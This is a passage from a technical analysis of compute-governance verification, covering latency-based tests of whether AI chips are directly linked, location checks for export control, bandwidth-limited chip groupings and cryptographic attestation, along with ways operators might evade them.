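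The radio result should carry over to cables if the chips learn only the messages and their arrival times. For fibre, R / v is 4.9 nanoseconds per metre of R, which gives the same crossover as above. For two metres of copper, R / v is about nine nanoseconds, and APNIC allows at least 75 nanoseconds for even a fast switch, so a timing test on copper had a wide margin. Poturalski and colleagues make the same comparison for radios. A Wi-Fi range of 100 metres gives a threshold of 333 nanoseconds, and other researchers had already reported forwarding delays of 40 nanoseconds. For WiMAX, a radio standard with a range of up to 50 kilometres, the threshold is about 166 microseconds.

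Measurement error shrinks the crossover. If each measured round trip can be wrong by up to e nanoseconds in either direction, the slowest reading from an honest direct link must still be lower than the fastest reading from a switched path. That requires

L − M < (S − e) / 4.9

An error of 20 nanoseconds reduces the two crossovers to 16 and 57 metres. With an error of 100 nanoseconds, the verifier can't reliably distinguish a path through a 100-nanosecond switch from a direct link, even when both are the same length, and the crossover for a 300-nanosecond switch falls to 41 metres. Raising the limit so that the error doesn't exclude honest links doesn't help, because any forwarding device also gets the extra time.

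No two GPUs in NVIDIA's racks have a direct link, but a verifier might still want to know whether two GPUs in an NVL576 share a rack, which means distinguishing a path through one switch from a path through three. The two extra switches double the crossover, to about 41 metres if each switch adds 100 nanoseconds and 122 metres if each adds 300. The fibres in an NVL576 will probably be no longer than about ten metres, so timing with a precise enough clock could probably distinguish pairs in the same rack from pairs in different racks.

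### Four links and four limits

The table compares four direct links with a switched path inside one rack, which is the hardest alternative to exclude and has two metres of copper on each side of the switch. The calculation allows 150 nanoseconds each way for the link circuits and no time for the chip to reply. On these assumptions, the switched round trip takes 537 nanoseconds with a 100-nanosecond switch and 937 with a 300-nanosecond one. The gap is the switched time minus the direct time, so a negative gap means the switched reply arrives first.

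| Direct link | Round trip | Gap, S = 100 ns | Gap, S = 300 ns | Can one limit separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m of copper in a rack | 318 ns | 218 ns | 618 ns | yes |
| 10 m of fibre between neighbouring racks | 398 ns | 139 ns | 539 ns | yes, if the error stays below about 70 ns |
| 50 m of fibre along a row | 790 ns | −253 ns | 147 ns | only from the slower switch, with the same small error |
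| 500 m of fibre between buildings | 5,200 ns | −4,663 ns | −4,263 ns | no |

The 50-metre case is ambiguous because the result depends on how fast the operator's switch could be. The verifier would have to know the speed of the fastest switch on the market and assume the operator has nothing faster.

The next table applies four latency limits to the same links and paths. Its last column gives the greatest distance at which a chip could pass, if the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and that the circuits add no delay.

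| Limit on the round trip | Direct links wrongly rejected | Switched paths wrongly accepted | Farthest a passing chip could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 ns | 10 m, 50 m and 500 m | none | 52 m |
| 450 ns | 50 m and 500 m | none | 67 m |
| 850 ns | 500 m | the 100 ns switch | 127 m |
| 5,300 ns | none | both | 794 m |

Lowering the limit reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. At 350 nanoseconds the test works only for copper, and an honest operator with fibre between neighbouring racks fails it. At 5,300 nanoseconds every honest link passes, but so would a path inside one rack that crossed more than 20 switches of 100 nanoseconds each. The 450-nanosecond limit looks best in the table but is the most sensitive to measurement error. If readings can be wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the 10-metre fibre can measure 498 nanoseconds and fail, while the path through the faster switch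 can measure 437 and pass.

O'Gara and colleagues describe fixing chips into a predefined pod, or capping how many chips an owner may interconnect. Either rule requires the verifier to know which chips are joined, so the test must rarely miss a real connection (a false rejection) or report one that doesn't exist (a false acceptance).

### How precisely a chip can time its neighbour

Ordinary GPU software is far too imprecise for these limits. *SURMA* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured round trips on a server with eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs. Access to a GPU's own memory took 463 nanoseconds, and access to another GPU's memory over NVLink took 1,136. The paper gives 2,000 nanoseconds as typical for Ethernet scale-up networks with a single layer of switches. Both networks have one switch between any two GPUs, but the 864-nanosecond difference equals the round trip on 88 metres of fibre,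 so a limit that suits one maker's network is wrong for another's.

Even on the same link, the delay depends on which part of the chip starts the exchange. The MI300A combines GPU and CPU cores in one package, and each MI300A in a server has a direct link to every other. Reading a neighbour's memory took 690 nanoseconds from a GPU program and 346 nanoseconds from the CPU cores. The 344-nanosecond difference corresponds to 35 metres of fibre.

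Traffic adds much larger delays. Shang and colleagues note that the round trip can rise to 30 microseconds when many GPUs send to one busy GPU, for example one that holds a popular expert. Light takes about that long to travel three kilometres of fibre and back. Congestion can only add delay, so a verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the shortest result. Alpay and Alpay do this when they locate rented GPUs over the internet.

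Repeating a latency test won't make it reliable if it times the normal exchanges of a training job. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) analysed about 300,000 such exchanges. GPUs in the same domain, running identical programs, reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, so the early ones had to wait. Most of the difference in arrival times came from variation in how long the matrix multiplications took. A 100-microsecond wait lasts as long as a round trip on ten kilometres of fibre. The GPUs' records also had no common clock, so Devraj and colleagues had to compare how long each GPU spent in an exchange instead of when it started.

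A more careful program can still fail to detect a switch. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026) describes timed one-way writes, with a completion signal attached, between GPUs in different servers over InfiniBand. The measured round trip was the same whether the two servers shared a switch or were on different switches joined by a further layer. The second route crosses extra switches, but the delay they added was too small to detect against the delay of the rest of the path.

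Software timing works better for the coarser question of whether two GPUs communicate over the scale-up or the scale-out network. For the small transfers in *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, the latency gap between the two was at least 11.8 microseconds. A scale-up link would need an extra 1.2 kilometres of fibre to close that gap, far more than any such link inside a building. Most of the gap comes from network cards and software, though, and engineers are working to reduce it. Ultra Ethernet's target for round trips starts at one microsecond, less than Shang and colleagues measured over NVLink. Scale-up round trips will also get longer in multi-rack domains.

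Trusted timing circuits in the link hardware would remove most of these errors. The chip's maker would place the timer and the reply circuit beside the link's transmitter and receiver, away from the cores and memory. By Howard's figures for Intel's optical chip, measuring at the link interfaces instead of the cores would cut 136 nanoseconds from a round trip, about the time light takes to travel through 14 metres of fibre and back. The reply time t would also be a known property of the circuit, if the verifier trusts the maker and nobody has altered the chip.

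Better circuits reduce e but don't change S. With a perfect clock, the crossover for a 100-nanosecond switch is still 20 metres, and Poturalski and colleagues' theorem already assumes perfect clocks. Trusted circuits make the 10-metre case dependable, but the 50-metre case is as ambiguous as before.

### A separate expected delay for each link

A single limit treats a 2-metre link and a 500-metre link alike. The verifier could instead keep a record of every link, with its type and length, and calculate the round trip it should have:

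E = 2 × (F + 4.9 × L) + t

The test then accepts only replies that arrive close to E. Under the table's assumptions, a reply over a 500-metre fibre should arrive after 5,200 nanoseconds, and one over a path of the same length through a 100-nanosecond switch would arrive after 5,400. A verifier with a good clock can tell these apart, so the test works for links of any length, provided the rival path is equally long.

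Poturalski and colleagues proved that a protocol of this kind can work for radios. Each device signs its position and the time of sending. The receiver calculates the distance once from the travel time and once from the two positions, and accepts the sender as a neighbour only if the results agree. The protocol is secure however quickly an intermediary forwards messages, provided the signal travels in a straight line and nobody has a faster signal than the one the protocol uses.

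Fibre in a data centre meets neither condition. It climbs to a cable tray and comes back down, and light in glass is slower than light in air. A rival path can therefore be both shorter and faster than the recorded fibre. If the two chips are g metres apart in a straight line, the time it could save in each direction is at most

4.9 × L − 3.3 × g

nanoseconds. A switch with a delay smaller than this could sit on the rival path without making the reply late. For the 10-metre fibre between neighbouring racks, whose centres are about 60 centimetres apart, the spare time is 47 nanoseconds, too little for a 100-nanosecond switch. For the 50-metre fibre along a row, with the racks 46 metres apart, it is about 90 nanoseconds, which still excludes that switch, but only just. Between buildings 490 metres apart, it is about 800, enough for either of the two example switches.

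For a given length of fibre, the worst case is a link between neighbouring racks that runs through a distant optical circuit switch. With 60 metres of fibre, the spare time is about 290 nanoseconds. Because the racks are next to each other, a short path would be easy to build, and timing alone could not distinguish it from the recorded one. Spare-time figures like this one are upper limits, because a real alternative path would also bend and would probably use ordinary fibre.

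The verifier has to measure the fibre's length independently, because an operator who recorded a 10-metre fibre as 40 metres would gain 147 nanoseconds of spare time in each direction. One way is to use a reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light into the fibre and times the reflections. Each metre of error in the length shifts the expected round trip by 9.8 nanoseconds. Poturalski and colleagues calculate that their protocol fails if an intermediary's delay is less than twice the sum of the timing error and the position error, both expressed as time. With a timing error of 10 nanoseconds and a length error of one metre, that threshold is about 30 nanoseconds, so a 100-nanosecond switch would still be detectable if the other conditions held.

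Measuring fibre lengths requires access to the site, but the number of measurements can be manageable even where the links change. A TPU v4 pod has 6,144 fibres running to its 48 optical switches, which can join them into 196,608 different connections. The verifier can measure each fibre and calculate the length of any connection by adding the lengths of its two fibres and the short path through the switch. These measurements don't prove that a particular reply travelled through a given fibre. Two connections of the same length have the same expected delay, so the verifier needs a signature from the replying chip to know which one it has timed.

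The type of link matters as much as its length. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), which presents a simulator for scale-up networks, treats the lane rate, encoding, propagation delay and error correction as separate choices that together determine how long an operation takes. Two cables of equal length can therefore have different values of F. One cable vendor measured about as much delay from retimers and error correction as the faster example switch adds. If the record omitted the retimers, the verifier would mistake a direct copper cable for a switched path.

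Per-link records are worth keeping for short, fixed fibres between racks in the same row, because the spare time there is shorter than the delay most switches would add. Most of the fibres planned for NVIDIA's multi-rack domains are that short. Links between buildings or through distant optical switches leave so much spare time that a correct delay is weak evidence of a direct path.

### Checks at the scale of countries

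Location checks for export control use the same physics, but the length of a data-centre link hardly affects them. A regulator checking whether an exported chip has reached a restricted country only needs to infer a short distance from a short response time, regardless of what the chip is connected to.

Such checks are becoming part of US policy. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location mechanism on export-controlled chips without prescribing a method (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since passed the bill (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covered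 more than 100,000 GPUs (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). This appears to be the software, described before its release in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, that estimates a chip's position from communication delays to servers run by NVIDIA.

Landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places, send the familiar timed challenge over the internet. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy.

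The main errors come from the internet. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. IAPS also expects a limit based on the vacuum speed of light to often reject chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps in more than half of cases, because real connections are too slow to meet it.

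Alpay and Alpay's second detailed test shows that the result depends heavily on the landmarks. They could only establish that a rented V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, was within 270 kilometres of its declared site, compared with 44 for the B200. This was because the nearest usable probe was farther away and gave a circle of 298 kilometres.

An operator can delay replies in both settings. AI Frontiers points out that at the scale of countries, a slowed chip could appear to be almost anywhere on the globe, which would itself look suspicious. In a data centre, however, a delay of a few hundred nanoseconds looks like a longer fibre.

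A 500-metre link adds 4.9 microseconds to a round trip, which widens a landmark's circle by about half a kilometre. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which IAPS uses as an example of a difficult border, are about 100 kilometres apart. A verifier who has a landmark in Gdansk and assumes fibre speed needs a reply within one millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. A 500-metre link inside the data centre would take up half a percent of that time.

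## Verification schemes that draw a boundary around a group of chips

In some verification schemes, the verifier draws a boundary around a group of chips, lets the chips inside communicate freely and restricts the traffic that crosses the boundary. The restriction should leave enough bandwidth for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) but too little for several groups to train one large model together. These schemes do not require testing any particular pair of chips.

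The boundary can be drawn around a server, a rack, the chips within a maximum distance of each other, or a scale-up domain. When a domain filled one server or one rack, at least two of these choices gave the same group. When a domain spans several racks, its boundary no longer matches that of a server or rack, and it contains far more computing power.

### The Fixed Set and the adjustable cap

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a small set of tightly linked chips that an owner can't easily network with other chips. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, each chip may connect only to the other chips in its pod. A root of trust, a protected part of the hardware that verifies the rest, secures the connections. The chips should also test for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware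 or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any.

A pod has to be large enough to serve the models customers want but too small to train a frontier model by itself. O'Gara and colleagues list the right pod size and the right limit on outside bandwidth as open questions.

The definition doesn't specify where the chips are, so a pod could in principle span a building. A pod in one cabinet is much easier to guard, though. Copper links kept all of a pod's chips within a rack or two, but fibre removes that limit.

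Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap them, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on a fixed list of chips. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether anyone can update the list securely. This is harder in Google's TPU pods because the scheduler replaces a faulty group of 64 chips by moving mirrors in an optical switch. A verifier would have to approve each replacement or authorise the spares in advance.

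O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser scheme, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and communicates with no more than a set number of others. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that number.

A cap on each chip's contacts does not by itself cap the size of the group. A cap of six direct neighbours would still allow a whole TPU v4 pod of 4,096 chips, because the chips forward one another's traffic. Even if the cap covered every chip that a chip exchanges data with, chip A could work with one set of 71 chips and chip B with a partly different set, and a chain of overlapping sets could run through the whole data centre. The rule has to require all chips in a group to hold the same list of members.

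Encryption could enforce such a list. If chips encrypted everything they sent, whoever issued the keys could decide which chips could read it, whether the link was one metre of copper or 500 metres of fibre. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues say NVLink ports would probably need circuits of their own. If manufacturers don't add them, chips could challenge one another at random moments, which is less secure.

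### A prototype with four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler version that measures bandwidth without checking identity. They joined two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, with one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. The boundary was the edge of the server. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent them to a database, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold.

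In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's first comparison, training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, 100,000 times the roughly 10 kilobytes per second sent during inference. Later training runs reached 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Image generation was the most demanding inference task, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, either as an alert or as a hard cap.

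They then tried to evade the alert with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before combining its results with those of the others. With 500 steps between exchanges, the total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the alert caught.

A hard cap would hinder DiLoCo much less than it would ordinary training. At 1 megabyte per second, ordinary training's 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to send, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The original run needed about an hour and a half to send its data at 2 gigabytes per second, so the cap would make ordinary training about 2,000 times slower and DiLoCo roughly 20 times slower. An evader could also exchange results even less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable limit would slow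 training by about 100 times.

The paper acknowledges that its monitoring program is trivially spoofable because it runs on the prover's own machines. It also acknowledges that reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference with a little training, may need much less traffic than the training it tested, as may methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The scheme cannot detect a run that fits inside the boundary.

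Sampling every 15 seconds also leaves gaps, so another alert triggers at 2 gigabytes per hour. A prover who stayed just under that limit could send about 48 gigabytes a day in short bursts, and would need 28 days to send one set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1.

Loading a model also exceeds the limit. DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 terabytes would take more than two weeks to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose exceptions for rare bursts, or a trusted server that checks the model before passing it on. Loading sends data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from training.

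The hardware was an easy test of the boundary. The servers had no NVLink, and the two GPUs in each communicated over PCIe at about 32 gigabytes per second, only 2.6 times the speed of the Ethernet link. The main text model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and ran on a single server with 160 gigabytes of memory, so the exchanges inside each layer never crossed the boundary.

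DeepSeek-R1 would need at least nine such servers, and every layer would have to exchange data between them. At the proposed limit, one such exchange, which is 470 megabytes in Xu and colleagues' example, would take nearly eight minutes. A bandwidth limit separates training from inference only if the boundary encloses a whole copy of the model.

### How much training fits inside one domain

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) draws the boundary around a whole rack, a GB200 NVL72 with 72 GPUs and 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. A device at the rack's edge would limit traffic to 1 gigabit per second each way, averaged over a minute. A router outside the rack would assign inference requests to racks at random, so that one rack could not reliably reach another by disguising its messages as requests. Lucid had not yet built the design when it published the brief.

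Lucid's limit is 125 times that of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, mostly because its group of GPUs is larger. Lucid allows about 1.7 megabytes per second for each GPU, and the prototype allows 0.5. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 megabytes per second for text alone, so their limit has to rise with the size of the group.

Lucid relies partly on a shortage of memory. It estimates that a copy of a model in training takes up 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times its guess for today's largest, would fill the memory of 36 to 71 racks. It also estimates that training such a model across restricted racks would take at least 350 times as much GPU time as usual. An AI research tool generated these estimates, so they are rough guides at best, but they allow a comparison between domains of different sizes.

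The table assumes that every chip has the memory and speed of a GPU in Lucid's rack, so that only the number of chips varies. The last column uses Lucid's figures for training a model of 6 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens and assumes that nothing crosses the boundary.

| Chips in the domain | Fast memory | Largest model with a full training copy inside | Time to train a 6-trillion-parameter model |
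|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 13.5 TB | 0.8–1.7 trillion parameters | does not fit |
| 384 | 72 TB | 4.5–9 trillion | about 2 years, if it fits |
| 576 | 108 TB | 6.8–13.5 trillion | about 17 months |
| 1,152 | 216 TB | 13.5–27 trillion | about 8 months |

A rack of 72 GPUs can't hold a training copy of the 6-trillion-parameter model, but a domain of 1,152 could train it within a year without sending any gradients across the boundary. The Huawei chips in a real 384-chip domain differ from these GPUs, and the planned domains of 576 and 1,152 would use newer GPUs that should shorten training. The estimates leave out failures and idle time, which would make training take longer.

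Larger domains also weaken the limit on traffic between groups. If the verifier keeps the allowance per GPU constant, a domain of 1,152 GPUs could send 2 gigabytes per second. It would take 11 minutes to send gradients the size of DeepSeek-R1's, while a single rack would take three hours. With DiLoCo's 500 steps of ten seconds each, the domains would exchange results about every 83 minutes, so 11 minutes of sending would add only modestly to the training time. A single rack would spend longer sending than computing.

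The random router becomes weaker in the same way. In a hall with 6,912 GPUs in racks of 72, a message sent through it reaches a particular rack about once in 96 attempts. If the same GPUs form six domains of 1,152, it reaches a particular domain about once in six attempts.

A verifier could keep the limit at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a domain of any size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that text requests for 1,152 GPUs would need only about 23 megabytes per second. But Lucid's worst case for image-heavy requests is 30 to 60 megabytes per second per rack, or up to 960 for sixteen times as many GPUs, so the operator would have to turn away some of those requests. A tighter limit also would not prevent training that fits inside the domain, so the group needs a maximum size too.

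### Server, rack, distance or declared domain

The server is a poor boundary for any of these machines. A compute tray in an NVL72 holds four GPUs, which together can send 7.2 terabytes per second to the rest of the rack over NVLink. If the verifier restricts that traffic, the operator can't serve a model that needs more than four GPUs, such as DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per parameter. If the verifier exempts NVLink, the boundary is effectively the whole scale-up domain, whether that has 72 GPUs or 1,152.

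Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth tray by tray, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. These cards can restrict the traffic that passes through them, but NVLink cables leave the tray by a separate route. A tray-level limiter would therefore have to treat the NVLink domain as a single group. Copper NVLink racks already have this problem, and longer links only raise the number of GPUs that can exchange traffic without going through the cards.

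A rack is a good boundary for an NVL72 because it holds exactly one scale-up domain. A rack boundary would split a CloudMatrix 384, an NVL576 or an NVL1152, whose fastest links run between racks. A verifier could require limits on those links, which would turn an NVL576 back into eight groups of 72 and an NVL1152 into eight of 144. That rule is workable, but few buyers would pay for an optical network they are not allowed to use. A verifier who overlooked the links would count eight groups in an NVL576 instead of one.

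A verifier that groups chips by distance can both split one domain and merge separate ones. Suppose it counts all GPUs within five metres of cable as one group, and eight racks of 72 GPUs stand side by side. If the cables run up to an overhead tray and back down, five metres reaches only the next rack. The verifier would place a GPU in a middle rack in a group of 216 and one in an end rack in a group of 144, whether the racks formed one domain of 576 or eight separate domains of 72. An owner could also spread the racks of a large domain around the hall to hide it.

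The declared scale-up domain matches the group that actually shares fast links, so it is the most sensible boundary for all four sizes. But the declaration has to state whether it counts GPU packages or the chips inside them. NVIDIA renamed its Vera Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72 because it switched from counting chips to counting packages, and the number of packages stayed the same. A rule that allowed at most 100 GPUs in a domain would accept the rack as NVL72 and reject it as NVL144. The name NVL576 has changed meaning for the same reason.

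Long optical links make a false declaration harder to expose, though they don't change what a declared domain means. An operator who declares 72 GPUs might have connected 576, with the other racks in a different room.

| Boundary | Domain of 72 in one rack | Domains of 384, 576 or 1,152 | Effect of long optical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | cuts through the domain | cuts through the domain | small, because NVLink already leaves the server over copper |
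| Rack | matches the domain | cuts through the domain | serious if the verifier overlooks links between racks |
| Distance | may include GPUs of other domains | may miss members and include outsiders | fatal |
| Declared domain | matches the domain | matches the domain | undeclared members can be farther away |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes drawing the boundary around the whole data centre and monitoring its link to the outside world, which avoids the question of where each domain ends. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that monitoring this link would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price upfront, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for tapping the traffic inside. But a boundary that wide encloses enough chips to train a frontier model, so limiting bandwidth across it can't prevent training. The verifier would have to examine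 the content of the traffic, as network taps do, or check the work inside by other means.

### Why every link has to have a meter

Defenders of these schemes can argue that long optical links are harmless because the schemes limit bandwidth, not distance. Data leaving a group has to pass through a port, and a meter on that port gives the same reading whether the cable is two metres long or 500. This argument holds for server, rack and declared-domain boundaries, but only if the verifier knows every port, which is hard to ensure.

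Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol requires the prover to attest that the monitoring covers all links between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. Their own program read only the main Ethernet card and PCIe. They acknowledge that a complete monitor would cover all the physical network cards and the management networks, which operators use to control the machines. The gap hardly mattered in their setup, which had two servers joined by one cable.

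A rack in an NVL576 is much harder to cover. Each GPU's 14.4 terabits per second of NVLink takes 72 lanes in each direction. If the links between racks carried the full bandwidth, 5,184 lanes would leave each rack, and even a third of that bandwidth would take 1,728. One lane carries 25 gigabytes per second, which is 200 times Lucid's limit for a whole rack and 25,000 times the limit in the prototype.

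One unmetered lane would defeat the scheme. Training needs far less traffic between copies of a model than within one, because the GPUs in a group can average their gradients before sending them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry those averages between supposedly separate groups. One lane could send DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 terabytes in 54 seconds. That is too slow for ordinary training with ten-second steps, but DiLoCo exchanges data only once every 500 steps, so the transfer would add about 1% to the running time.

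The meters also have to be in the right place. The prototype's program ran on the servers, but the optical links of an NVL576 start at the switches. A program on a server could count what its GPUs send over NVLink without detecting how much of it goes on to another rack. A switch can identify only the devices plugged into it. If the declared domain is the boundary, the important ports are the spare ones on the switches, which could connect to a domain elsewhere.

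In 2023, US officials dropped a limit on each chip's interconnect speed because companies could game it too easily, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of US export controls from the think tank CSIS. The 2023 rules added a criterion for chips designed for large networks. The dropped limit applied to the design of a single chip, whereas a boundary limits the total traffic of a group, so its failure doesn't carry over directly. It does suggest that a limit needs to cover whole systems.

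To guard against hidden links, Lucid proposes that inspectors open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. The site would then rely on cameras, custom enclosures and random spot checks. Inspectors have more to search when links can reach further. A hidden copper link at NVLink speed has to end within about a metre, so searching the rack and its neighbours would find the other end. A hidden fibre can leave through the same overhead tray as thousands of legitimate ones and end in another hall.

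## Evidence of a direct link that does not rest on distance

A verifier who can't rely on distance can still use cryptographic handshakes, signed device reports, a count of every port, physical inspection and measured bandwidth. Each supports a different meaning of "adjacent", and most require the verifier to trust the maker of the chips. None of these methods has a built-in limit on cable length, though long fibre can distort the port count and the bandwidth measurement.

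### How chips authenticate one another

Chips can use the same kind of key pair as in attestation to exchange a random session key. They then encrypt their traffic with that key, because public-key operations are far too slow for terabytes per second.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a whole cluster could do this. Their proposal, flexHEG, adds an auditable "guarantee processor" to each accelerator inside a tamper-evident enclosure. In one design, the processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data enters the chip. The devices form a cluster in seven steps:

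1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor works out which devices it has to send to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside governance body that signs its approval or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key for its own outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it.
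6. The recipients recover the session key with their private keys. They can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

A sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, so it can send them all one encrypted copy. But an attacker who compromises one recipient can read the sender's traffic and forge more of it. To limit forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a digest of what they have sent.

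The approvals show which chips can decrypt one another's data, so they are evidence that those chips belong to the same group, whatever the length of the cable. An approval can also have a time limit, which would help where an optical circuit switch can give a chip new neighbours. The verifier has to trust the guarantee processors, their enclosures and the table of public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

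The encryption seems affordable. Petrie and Aarne estimate 75 operations per byte for AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and also lets the receiver detect changes. NVLink on an H100 carries 900 gigabytes per second, so the chip would need

900 × 10^9 × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10^13 operations per second

or about 3% of its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a language model on a Blackwell server lost between 1% and 7.5% of its throughput when the company turned on all its confidential-computing features, which include more than link encryption.

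Getting the hardware into data centres would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Replacing the network card would be quicker but would leave NVLink uncovered.

### Why encryption doesn't reveal a device in the middle

The handshake shows that someone with chip B's private key took part, but not what the messages passed through. If a packet switch sits between the two chips, it can forward the encrypted session key and all later data unchanged, and every cryptographic check will still succeed.

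NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that NVSwitches normally lie outside the trust boundary in a confidential multi-GPU system, so the sending GPU encrypts the data and the receiving GPU decrypts it. Because this protocol is designed to work through untrusted switches, it can't show that there is no switch between the GPUs.

Replay protection doesn't reveal a relay either. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an encrypted channel in which both ends keep a message counter, so a recorded message fails when an attacker sends it again. A relay that forwards each message once and in order passes this check.

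A switch that adds up partial results needs keys, so Petrie and Aarne would treat it as another flexHEG device, and the handshake would reveal it to the verifier. A switch that only forwards packets needs no keys and does not show up in the handshake.

Petrie and Aarne list hidden bridge devices, which could combine supposedly separate clusters, among the threats to flexHEG. If the link is encrypted, a bridge without an approved key can still copy, delay or drop the encrypted data, but it can't bring an outside chip into the exchange. Encryption may therefore be enough for a verifier who only wants to limit which chips belong to a group, but it doesn't prove that the link between them is direct.

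### Checking a sample of the traffic

Hardware that can't encrypt everything could authenticate a random sample instead. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the sender attaches a tag to every block of data, but only some tags are genuine. A secret seed shared with the receiver determines which ones. The receiver checks a random portion of the genuine tags, so that an attacker can't use a spare flexHEG device to find out which changes would go unnoticed.

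If one block in N has a genuine tag and the receiver checks a fraction q of those, an attacker who alters k blocks escapes detection with probability of about

(1 − q/N)^k

With N = 100 and q = 1/2, an attacker who alters 100 blocks escapes detection about 61% of the time, and one who alters 1,000 escapes less than 1% of the time. The cryptographic work falls by a factor of about N, from 3% of an H100's capacity to 0.03%.

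The sample protects much less than full encryption. The data is unencrypted, so a hidden chip on the line could read all of it, although it couldn't feed many altered blocks back undetected. Petrie and Aarne also warn that the remaining uncertainty makes the system's guarantees much harder to reason about. A device that forwards every block unchanged passes the check, as it does with full encryption.

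### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

NVIDIA's GPUs already produce signed reports that rely on a unique key burned into each chip at the factory. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that the H100's report includes the device's identity, measurements of its firmware and its security settings. NVIDIA's remote attestation service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a list of claims.

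NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* mostly describes the GPU itself. It lists the model, an identifier, the driver and firmware versions, the state of the debugging features, and whether the random number in the report matches the one the verifier sent. Version 3.0 also has an optional claim that lists the GPU's interfaces to NVSwitches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has an optional list of a switch's interfaces to GPUs.

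Together these lists come close to a signed link map. A server with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches has 32 GPU-switch pairs. If every GPU connects to every switch, each pair should appear in both the GPU's list and the switch's list. A verifier could look for pairs that appear in only one.

NVIDIA's own tool attests the GPUs, then the switches, and then checks that they are connected in the expected configuration, according to *Architecture*, NVIDIA's guide to the tool. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run on eight GPUs and four switches, the only layout that the Hopper version of PPCIE mode supports, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

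Even a complete set of lists would omit the length and speed of a cable, the number of lanes in use and any connection between two switches, because the claims have no fields for them. The optical links of an NVL576 run between switches, so an operator could join two racks without changing any entry for a GPU. The lists are evidence of common membership inside one server. Cable length doesn't affect them, but they don't establish that a link is direct, because an identifier shows only which device is at the other end, not what lies between.

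The evidence can also become outdated. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and an optical circuit switch could rearrange the links moments later. An outside verifier would have to repeat the check at unpredictable times and choose the random number for each check itself. In NVIDIA's example, the tool generates its own number, and it can also load evidence from a file the user provides.

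### The attacks NVIDIA leaves out

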